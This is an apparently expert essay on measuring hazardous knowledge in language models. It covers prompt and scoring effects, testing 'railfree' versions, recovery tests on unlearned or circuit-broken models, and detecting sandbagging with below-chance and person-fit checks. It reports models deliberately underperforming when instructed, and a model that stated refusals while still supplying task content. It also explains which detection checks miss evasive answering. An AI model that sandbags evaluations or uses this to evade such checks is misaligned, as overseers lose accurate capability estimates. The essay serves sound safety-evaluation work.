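Evaluators often test a model zero-shot and score its first answer, but an attacker can give the same model examples, time to reason, many attempts and a search engine.

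Worked examples in the prompt can greatly change a model's score. The table shows some of Lee and colleagues' results for base models given different numbers of examples.

| Model and test | Letters, none | Letters, one | Letters, ten | Cloze, none | Cloze, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, HellaSwag | 25.2% | 74.6% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
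| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B, MMLU | 78.2% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 46.8% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ARC-Easy | 67.4% | 49.9% | 37.9% | 55.0% | 70.0% |

Without examples in the prompt, all three models score near chance on HellaSwag when they answer by letter. A single example raises Mistral Small's score to 74.6%, and the model can hardly have learned everyday reasoning from one question. Llama 3.2 1B stays at chance even with ten examples, though its cloze scores show that it can often identify the correct answer. On ARC-Easy, examples lower its letter score by almost 30 points. Evaluators would therefore underestimate Llama 3.2 1B if they tested only with ten examples, and Mistral Small if they tested only without examples.

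The correct answers to the examples should be spread evenly across the answer letters, as they are in *OLMES*. If the examples cover the hazardous subject, the model's score could improve because they taught it the format or because they taught it some of the subject matter. Using examples on a harmless subject makes it possible to tell these effects apart.

Written reasoning matters most for questions that need several steps, such as the WMDP-Cyber question about a program's output, because a model that has to reply with one letter can't write out the calculation. But more reasoning doesn't always raise the score. Li, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4 did slightly worse on MMLU in its extended reasoning mode, perhaps because it reasoned too much about simple questions. Evaluators should therefore test a model both with and without written reasoning.

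Asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer improves accuracy if the model chooses the correct option more often than any other. Suppose it chooses the right option 40% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20% of the time. Taking the most common of five answers, with ties broken at random, raises its accuracy to about 51%. With a hundred answers, it would almost always be right. If the model usually makes the same mistake, this method lowers its accuracy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a way to check which is the case, by comparing the majority of five answers with the first answer and recording how often all five agree.

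The filtered models' success with the abstracts suggests that a search tool could make up for much of what a model lacks. *Deep Ignorance* found that no safeguard it tested, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

With a larger budget of time or computation, a model can do work that no question set covers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a task in which the model must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the tool. An evaluator can run any test at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it isn't yet the model's best.

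### Refusals that look like ignorance

Suppose a model refuses 69% of the questions on a four-option test and gets 80% of the others right. If the evaluator counts refusals as errors, the model scores 0.31 × 80%, or 24.8%. A model that guessed on every question would score about 25%.

Unreadable replies cause a similar problem. A model might answer "knots" when the software is set up to read a letter. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends any multiple-choice reply that its software can't interpret to a second model, which judges whether the reply indicates the correct option. Evaluators can also read the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. This requires no reply, so the software can rank the letters even when the model would have refused. But a model trained to refuse may give all four letters very low probabilities, and their order may then mean little. Evaluators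 who use this method should report the four letters' total probability.

Excluding refusals from the score is better than counting them as errors, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and compared its results on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with those of other models. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. The questions it answered may not be representative, because a model trained for safety is likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, which matter most.

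Refusals are also hard to count. In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned some credit. It would decline, offer a supposedly safer alternative and then include much of what the original task required. Software that looked only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have recorded no capability.

Testers therefore ask developers for a version without safeguards. *SecureBio's GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such models "railfree" or "helpful-only". The developer has switched off the external filters, and the model has no learned habit of refusing. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026 showed that both conditions are necessary. SecureBio tested several versions built on the same underlying model, using a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can get around companies' checks on synthetic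 DNA orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Biology filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The railfree version scored 69.8%. Someone testing only the production version would have seen it refuse every question and, counting refusals as failures, given it a score of zero. Switching off the filters revealed the capability in the first version but not in the updated one. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported how rarely the first one refused.

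The production result still shows what an ordinary user could get from the model without bypassing the safeguards. However, SecureBio notes that users might get past the filters with jailbreaks, and that a developer may turn them off for trusted customers. The production score can therefore support an argument that the safeguards control the risk, but an argument that the model lacks the capability has to be based on the railfree score.

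On the Virology Capabilities Test, the first version with its filters off scored about 61%, not counting refusals, compared with 21.6% for human experts. It scored about the same on a revised test designed to have fewer shortcuts.

Developers use versions with fewer safeguards in their own tests too. OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, without production safeguards on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100% on one of them. An outside evaluator who can't get such a version can report what the model did with its safeguards on, but shouldn't present a low score as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

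### Settings to vary before calling a score the model's best

The cheapest checks come first, apart from obtaining the right version of the model, which affects all the others.

1. Test a version with no filters and no learned refusals. If none is available, limit the claim to the version tested.
2. Read a sample of the replies. Count refusals, unreadable answers and how often the model chose each letter.
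3. Give the model questions in the same format with the answer in a supplied passage. If it fails these, its score on the real test can't show ignorance.
4. Score the test with letters, with cloze and with generated answers. For cloze, try a correction for length and one for unusual words.
5. Rotate the options so that each appears under every letter, then average the results.
6. Add one, five and ten worked examples, with the correct letters evenly spread.
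7. Allow written reasoning, and increase the budget until the score stops rising.
8. Take several answers to each question and compare the majority with the first.
9. Add the tools that a realistic attacker would have, and report these results separately from those that measure what the model has memorized.
10. Train the model on harmless multiple-choice questions and repeat the test.

With this many combinations, the highest score will be partly luck. The evaluator can use half of the questions to choose the best settings and report the score on the other half. The evaluator should also put a positive control, a model that has the knowledge, through the same steps.

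## Testing whether knowledge is missing or only suppressed

An unlearning method may leave knowledge in a model's weights and only stop the model from using it. The model may then score near chance under every prompt and scoring method an evaluator tries. Someone who downloads the model can train it further, and an evaluator can do the same before claiming that the model lacks the knowledge. A recovery test uses further training, or a direct change to the model's activations, to check whether the knowledge is still there.

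### How a recovery test works

Suppose an altered model no longer picks knots as the unit for a ship's speed. The evaluator trains it briefly on cooking recipes and asks again. If it now picks knots, it can't have learned the answer from the recipes, so the information was already in its weights. One right answer could be luck, so evaluators compare scores on hundreds of questions before and after the training.

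Training on sailing manuals would be harder to interpret, because the model might learn the answers from the manuals. The evaluator then needs a control, a similar model that never had the knowledge, and gives it the same training. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the altered model's score rises from 26% to 55% and the control's from 26% to 35%. This would suggest that about 9 points of the altered model's gain came from the manuals and the other 20 from suppressed knowledge.

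The surest control is a second model trained from scratch on data that excludes the subject, but few researchers can afford to train one. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that in earlier tests, researchers often retrained a model on the material it had been made to unlearn, without a reliable baseline for how quickly a model that lacked the knowledge would learn it. Deeb and Roger instead used training material that didn't contain the answers.

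### Early tests on unlearned models

Deeb and Roger began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has really removed that fact, the altered weights would look no different had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps in predicting another.

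Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then trained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. This training couldn't teach the model the 157 facts, but it could undo a general tendency to suppress such facts.

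The researchers tried RMU and two other unlearning methods on historical dates, MMLU questions and a selection of WMDP questions with little overlap. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the altered model always regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training. Much stronger unlearning with RMU lowered accuracy on other material to 25%, but training still recovered the historical dates, so the model had evidently kept those facts while losing most of its general ability.

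The 88% figure doesn't allow for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as recovering 36% of the original score. A model that scored 62% would recover 89% by this measure, but only 82% of the original's advantage over chance. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the conclusion for these methods, but it would matter for a method with a recovery rate of 40%.

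Deeb and Roger also checked both ways the test could mislead. To see whether the training taught the answers, they used randomly generated birthdays and a model that had never seen them. After training on some of the birthdays, the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, against 25% for guessing. Part of that excess is probably luck, since they tried six learning rates and kept the best result. To see whether the test could find hidden knowledge, they hid some in a model. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Its score fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

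Invented birthdays were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the score was not far from that of the model that had never seen the birthdays. A method that passes a recovery test on facts added by brief late training may therefore fail on facts learned in pretraining, which is where models normally acquire hazardous knowledge.

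Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed far less training. They tested two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model simply to refuse questions on the hazardous topics. They then trained each model on ten samples of material that unlearning is meant to preserve, such as general biology, with no overlap with the hazardous documents. The table gives the scores on WMDP-Bio.

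| Zephyr-7B | Before further training | After ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64.4% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The model that had only learned to refuse has the lowest score in the first column. Łucki and colleagues scored the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer, and this still didn't reveal what the model knew. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered completely.

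They also restored the RMU model's score without training. They compared its activations with those of the original model, found one direction in each layer that accounted for the difference, and removed it while the model ran. The score rose to 64.7%. So few directions could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so this is very strong evidence that the answers were still in the weights.

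### When a higher score isn't recovered knowledge

The post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, on the forum LessWrong, describes training six altered versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, which contained no biology. The RMU version's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the unaltered model.

Another version, made with a form of gradient ascent, rose from 26.4% to 54.1%. Its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the author suspects a general repair of the model more than a specific recovery of biology. That is a fair objection to the claim that the method had suppressed biology in particular. But mathematics problems don't teach virology, so it is a weaker objection to the claim that the biology knowledge was still there.

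But the mathematics training could restore a model's skill at taking tests. Cues in the answer options can be enough for a score of 40% to 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so they could fully explain the results of two of the six versions, which scored 40.4% and 44.3% after the training. They could not fully explain a score of 69.5%. Using the robust subset, or scoring the model without showing it the options, would reduce this ambiguity.

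A restored score also doesn't guarantee useful answers. After a change to the activations of two versions, like the one Łucki and colleagues made, the author read some of the explanations they gave for newly correct answers. Only 40% of one version's explanations and 47% of the other's supported the answer. For questions the versions had answered correctly all along, the figures were 63% and 60%, so the earlier unlearning caused much of the confusion. The samples were small, but an attacker who recovers a model's multiple-choice score may have more work to do before the model can explain anything reliably.

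### Circuit breaking and data filtering under further training

Unlike these earlier tests on WMDP, *Deep Ignorance* had models trained on filtered data as controls. The team compared them with models trained on unfiltered data that had then undergone circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while activations on harmless text stay the same. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which the team disturbed the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trained the model to resist.

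EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, gives the scores before any further training. (Some differ by less than a point from those in the paper.)

| 6.9-billion-parameter model | Letters, robust questions | Cloze | Effect of training on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | – |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | Safeguard soon fails |
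| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | Safeguard soon fails |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | No improvement |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | No improvement |

Circuit breaking looks like the better safeguard by letter score. The circuit-broken model with adversarial training answered about 57 fewer of the 868 robust questions correctly than the weakly filtered model. Its cloze score was the same as the strongly filtered model's, and both were at chance.

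The team then trained the models on Wikipedia articles, which have little to do with hazardous biology. The effect of circuit breaking soon disappeared, with or without adversarial training, but the filtered models didn't improve. So the models with the lowest letter scores had more recoverable knowledge than the filtered ones. An evaluator who compared these safeguards by multiple-choice score would have picked the one that an attacker could undo by training on Wikipedia.

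Next, the team trained the models on 24,453 biology papers that included sources for the WMDP-Bio questions. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 weight updates. This training could teach the answers rather than recover suppressed knowledge, so the filtered models serve as the control for the circuit-broken ones. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training. The filtered models also improved but ended noticeably below that level. If the papers alone could teach the material so quickly, the filtered models should have caught up too.

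The control is imperfect because the filters also removed harmless biology that might have helped a model learn from the papers. Some of the circuit-broken model's faster progress could therefore reflect better general preparation. The Wikipedia result doesn't have this problem, because those articles couldn't have taught either model much of what the test covers.

One attack seems to have produced a false alarm. The team optimized a disturbance to the models' activations on 32 separate questions and applied it during the test. The filtered models' letter scores rose a surprising amount, but their cloze scores did not. Both should have risen if the attack had uncovered hidden knowledge of biology. The team suspects that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who saw only the letter scores might have concluded that filtering had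 failed.

The model that combined the strong filter with circuit breaking had a letter score of exactly 25.00%, which is perfect by the usual criterion. The strong filter alone gave 35.4%, so the last ten points came from circuit breaking. But further training undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model, and it would probably do the same here. Circuit breaking also lowered the model's HellaSwag score from 55.9% to 48.0%.

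The team claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to further training, meaning that its score stays below the unfiltered model's. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. The team thinks an attacker would find it harder to collect suitable text, especially on subjects more dangerous than those in WMDP, but nobody has measured how much effort that would take.

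### Relearning against a model that never saw the data

*SHRED* applies the control design to a newer unlearning method, also called SHRED, which lowers the probability of the most informative words in the unwanted text. The test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, rather than WMDP. The researchers made models unlearn 400 question-answer pairs, then trained them on 40 of those pairs for 200 steps. The control had never seen any of the 400. The score is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer.

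| Model | Rise after relearning | Rise beyond the control's |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.05 | – |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The control's gain suggests that the 40 examples account for about 0.05 of SHRED's 0.15, so some of the knowledge SHRED removed probably came back, though far less than with the older methods. Without the control, we couldn't tell how much came from the examples, because memorizing those 40 questions could raise the average over all 400 by as much as 0.10.

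According to the paper, the NPO and RMU models scored near zero before relearning. But its main results list scores of 0.29 and 0.82 for versions of these methods, and a score of 0.82 can't rise by 0.67. The relearning test must therefore have used different versions, so its figures don't describe the models in the main results.

SHRED also might not do as well on hazardous knowledge. The models learned about the fictitious authors in a late round of training, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned then are easier to remove. On WMDP-Cyber, SHRED lowered accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, except at settings that ruined the model's MMLU score. The SHRED researchers consider WMDP-Cyber outside the method's scope because its questions cover much that the unlearning documents don't.

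### When nothing comes back

Recovering knowledge shows that it was present, but failing to recover it shows only that a particular method didn't bring it back. In the LessWrong experiment on a variant of RMU, removing the direction in the model's activations that controlled refusals made it stop refusing harmful requests altogether. Its WMDP-Bio score didn't rise, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Yet training the same variant on mathematics problems raised its score by 23.8 points, so the refusal test's result, though precise, did not prove that the knowledge was missing.

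Łucki and colleagues found something similar with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Reading its answers from the activations in its intermediate layers gave 31.8% accuracy at the best layer, only slightly more than its ordinary output, but removing one direction per layer recovered all of the lost accuracy.

Retraining can also fail to recover knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, training on some of the facts might not release the others. Some safeguards are designed to make further training slow or difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one and recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model, but only after a wider search of learning rates and training lengths. An evaluator who tried only one setting might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

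How much training is enough to test for suppressed knowledge depends on the training material. Unrelated material can't teach the model the subject, so more training can only make the test more thorough, unless it damages the model or improves its test-taking skill. Material on the subject can teach the model new knowledge as well as reveal what it already had, and no fixed number of steps separates the two effects. *Deep Ignorance* lists ten earlier studies that tried to bring out hazardous biology knowledge by further training. Four stopped after 20 steps or fewer, and none went beyond 3,000. Recovering the knowledge within those limits can show that a safeguard is weak, but failing to recover it in 20 steps is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

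An evaluator without a control model can use control questions instead. These would cover facts similar to the real ones but that the model can't already know, such as invented facts. The training material would need to contain equivalent information about both sets. If the model then improved faster on the real facts, that would suggest it already had some knowledge of them. The invented facts would have to be as easy to learn as the real ones, which is simple to arrange for birthdays but difficult for virology.

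Skills are harder to test than facts. Deeb and Roger's method requires questions whose answers don't help with one another, and they note that programming can't be divided this way. Training a model on some programming tasks would teach it others. Much of cybersecurity has the same problem, so a claim that a model can't find software flaws needs a control model even more than a claim about biology facts does.

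Filtering may also work less well for behavior than for knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to train to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The paper's explanation is that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, whereas a model can agree to a harmful request without knowing any particular fact.

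### From seven billion parameters to frontier models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with one to eight billion parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training them once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and never trained them to follow instructions.

The unlearning and circuit-breaking results show that a model can score near chance while retaining nearly complete knowledge. Nothing about a larger model would make that impossible, so a developer who says that unlearning works better at scale should have to show it with a recovery test on the model in question.

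The encouraging results for filtering are harder to extend to frontier models, which are far larger than the models in either set of experiments. A more capable model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. It might also need far fewer than 10,000 steps to catch up. However, in the experiments mentioned earlier with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering had a greater effect on the larger models.

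Cost is the main obstacle to testing whether this resistance holds in the largest models. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, and a frontier developer would have to spend far more to train a filtered and an unfiltered version of its largest model. It could instead train filtered and unfiltered pairs at several smaller sizes, train each pair further on the same biology papers, and measure how many steps the filtered model needs to catch up at each size. If that number fell steadily as the models grew, resistance measured at seven billion parameters would be weak evidence of resistance in a model a hundred times larger.

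## Looking for deliberate underperformance in the answers

Recovery tests require training a model or changing its activations, and outside evaluators often can't do either. But they can examine the model's answers, which may show a pattern if the model is giving wrong answers on purpose. Clinical psychologists have looked for such patterns in people's answers for decades.

### Symptom validity testing

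Psychologists use symptom validity testing to help judge whether someone is faking memory loss, deafness or another impairment. They ask a long series of questions, usually with two options each, about the thing the person claims not to remember or perceive. A person who really can't tell has to guess and will get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer right must know which answers to avoid.

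*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would make ten wrong choices in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so the suspect evidently could tell which set was worth more.

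The same reasoning works for a model. One that guesses on all 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio will get 318 right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.4. The threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1.645 standard deviations below the average, or about 293 right answers (23.0%). One guessing model in twenty would score that low by chance, so an evaluator should use a stricter threshold before accusing a developer of hiding something. The threshold at the 0.1% level is about 21.2%.

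### Low scores that don't come from avoiding the answer

Before applying the below-chance test, an evaluator has to check how often each letter is correct in the answer key. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) describes a small model compressed so heavily that each weight in its main layers could take only three values. The compressed model answered A to 98.6% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU and scored 22.97%. That is more than five standard errors below 25%, so an evaluator using a simple below-chance test would wrongly conclude that the model was avoiding the right answers. GPT-2 scored 23.1% on MMLU for the same reason.

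Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, give a threshold that allows for this. If a model's choice of letter has nothing to do with which option is correct, its expected score is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

where p is the share of questions for which a letter is correct and q is the share for which the model picks it. The lowest possible value is the share of the rarest letter in the key. A score reliably below that value can't come from a preference for certain letters. Shuffling the options so that every letter is correct equally often raises the minimum to 1/m, and the ordinary test then applies.

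Attractive wrong options can also pull an ignorant model below chance, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Gan and colleagues say that a score below the minimum shows a model using its knowledge of the correct option to avoid it, but attractive wrong options could also explain a small shortfall. They could hardly explain a score near zero from a model that does well when asked to try. Even a score that low doesn't prove intent, as Gan and colleagues note.

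### Why the test misses most underperformance

With a balanced key and few misleading distractors, the below-chance test seldom flags anyone who really doesn't know the answers, but it often misses people who are faking. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that in laboratory studies such tests correctly classify about 95% of people answering honestly but catch only 40% to 60% of fakers. About 40% of fakers simply choose wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

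Real patients may be even harder to catch. Erdodi (2023), in *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, examined the results of 470 patients on two memory tests of this kind. None scored below chance, although many failed other checks for faking. Erdodi found that clinicians can set the threshold well above chance, because the tests are so easy that even a single error is a strong sign that a result isn't credible. More than 95% of the patients who passed all the other checks got a perfect score, and all 40 patients with dementia scored above chance.

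An evaluator can borrow this idea by adding questions so easy that the model should get them right if it tries. A model that has lost only hazardous knowledge should still be able to answer a question about what mitochondria do. If it also scores at chance on these easy questions, something else must be lowering its score, such as deliberate underperformance or general damage from unlearning.

The below-chance test is insensitive for models too. If a model avoids every answer it knows and guesses the rest, its expected score on a four-option test is (1 − k)/4, where k is again the share of answers it knows. To have an even chance of scoring below 23.0% on WMDP-Bio, it would have to know and avoid the answers to about 8% of the questions, or roughly 100. On a 100-question test, where the threshold is 17 right answers, the figure is about 30%. A model that knew every answer and got three-quarters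 of them wrong on purpose would score 25% on either test.

Cues in WMDP-Bio's answer options make deliberate underperformance even harder to detect. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can use them to score about 40% on the full test, so a model could hide much of what it knows and still score well above 23%.

### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical test on three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and had ten options, so the chance level was 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics), first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to underperform deliberately by answering as a much weaker model would.

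None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction, giving the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, but mostly by switching to letters in the middle of the list, choosing E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%. Its physics score fell from 27.4% to 16.6%, but its accuracy rose by almost 33 percentage points on the physics questions where E was correct.

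Cacioli also told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4%, in economics, and Phi's as low as 3.0%, while Llama's stayed above 10%. Qwen and Phi could therefore recognize right answers and avoid them, but they didn't do so when told to underperform.

The options were always in the same order in this study, so Llama might have preferred the text at E and F. In a preregistered follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), the same models answered 2,000 questions twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them rotated. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% in the rotated order, although the text at E had changed in every question. With the options rotated, Llama was right 72.1% of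 the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

The planned test on individual questions gave a less clear result. Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was answering by position. On 19.7%, it switched letters to choose the same answer text. On the rest it did neither, though it still tended to choose E, F or G. The content of the options therefore influenced its answers somewhat, but its overall preference for certain letters hardly changed.

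A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), has the result most relevant to chance-level scores. Llama-3-8B normally scored 38.4% on the same 2,000 questions. When Cacioli told it to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one, it chose option I for 99.9% of the questions and so scored 9.9%, almost exactly the chance level. Cacioli suggests several explanations, including that two steps were too many for a model of this size.

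Llama and the heavily compressed model both scored close to chance and gave a single letter almost every time. Llama could answer many more of the questions under ordinary instructions, but the compressed model probably couldn't. Malik and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the correct answers from the compressed model's final activations, and it was right only 26.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the original model. This isn't conclusive, because Łucki and colleagues also recovered little by reading activations from a model that still had the knowledge. If a model gives one letter almost every time, an evaluator can tell that its score is uninformative, but not whether it is underperforming deliberately.

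### Larger models told to underperform

Larger models are better at following an instruction to do badly. Gan and colleagues gave 250 four-option questions to Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each model to perform at a stated percentage of its ability. The questions were mostly on school science and general academic subjects. The table gives the share each model answered correctly.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
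|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% of ability | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | – |

The rarest letter was correct for 23.7% of the questions, so 1.2%, or three right answers out of 250, is far too low to come from ignorance or a preference for one letter. The below-chance test would catch both models there, and Gemini at the 40% request. It would not catch Claude Opus 5 at 22.4%, which is well within the range of guessing on 250 questions, even though the same model had answered 96.8% of the questions correctly.

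These models were following explicit instructions. To do the same unprompted, a model would also need to recognize that it was being tested and have some reason to do badly. The table shows only that a model that knows nearly all the answers can easily score at chance.

### Checking the pattern of answers

Many kinds of behavior can produce a chance-level score, so evaluators should also look at which letters a model picks, how its choices change when they shuffle the options, and how its accuracy varies with question difficulty. The table shows what to expect from three simple kinds of behavior on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often.

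| Behavior | Score | Letters chosen | After shuffling | Easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% | Roughly equal | No consistent choice | 25% on both |
| Answering by position | 25% | One or two dominate | Same letter, different text | 25% on both |
| Avoiding known answers | Below 25% | Often roughly equal | Avoids the same text | Lowest on easy questions |

Real models often combine these patterns. When Cacioli simply told Llama-3-8B to underperform, it chose E for about half of the questions but was still more likely to be right on the easier ones. In the third study, a check on letters and a check on difficulty gave the same result for only three of the six sets of adversarial instructions. For the other three, the conclusion of an evaluator who used only one check would have depended on which one they used.

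An evaluator can easily find a heavy preference for one letter from the answers alone. Gan and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to lower its score to a chosen level. When its accuracy had fallen to about 50%, it chose D for 74% of the questions. None of the six ordinary models they used for comparison chose any letter more than 30% of the time. But an even spread of letters doesn't rule out underperformance. When Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 one of their instructions, its score fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, and its answers remained spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

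We also don't know how often the letter check would wrongly flag an ordinary model. Many models favor some letters when they are unsure, and Cacioli warns that other stressful or unusual prompts might have the same effect as an instruction to underperform. The best comparison is with the same model's answers on a harmless subject where it also has to guess. If it spreads its guesses evenly there but answers C to every question about viruses, the difference needs explaining.

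Shuffling the answer options and asking each question in several orders can expose a preference for certain letters, and it can also help with the below-chance test. A model that doesn't know the answer will choose the correct text about a quarter of the time across the orders, while a model that avoids the correct answer will choose it much less often. As with any repeated questions, the evaluator should average the results for each question before running the test.

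**Difficulty.** People with a genuine impairment do worse as questions get harder. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people faking a cognitive deficit scored below chance on the easy questions and closer to chance on the hard ones. The people faking probably thought that someone with the deficit would fail questions that even badly impaired patients can answer.

Gan and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, using the answers of the six ordinary models. They then compared their altered model with a smaller one from the same family that had a similar overall score.

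| Model | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 62.1% |
| Altered to score lower | 75.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 41.4% |
| Smaller, naturally weaker | 73.4% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

The altered model got more of the easy questions wrong than the weaker model did but got far more of the hard ones right. A model that can answer 41% of the hard questions correctly ought to get more than 78% of the easy ones. This comparison is most useful for scores well above chance, because a model that chooses answers by position and one that knows nothing will both score about 25% at every level of difficulty.

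A more formal version of this check, the person-fit statistic, measures how surprising a set of right and wrong answers is, given the overall score. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested one on whether models refuse harmful requests. They told models that they were being evaluated and to be as cautious as possible, either with every request or only with some. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic detected at least 80% of the cases where a model became more cautious with only some requests. It detected only 35% of the cases where a model became more cautious with every request, because that looks much like the ordinary behavior of a more cautious model.

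Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these uniform changes, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of every kind. An evaluator could make a similar comparison by saving the answers from each version of a model. But the experiments covered refusals, not knowledge, and the models were following a prompt, so the checks might catch a model trained to evade them less often.

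A false-positive rate of 10% is also high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 underperform selectively and the check catches 9 of them. It will also flag 99 of the 990 ordinary models, so only about 8% of the flagged models will be sandbagging. A flag is therefore enough reason to examine a model further, but not to conclude that it is sandbagging.

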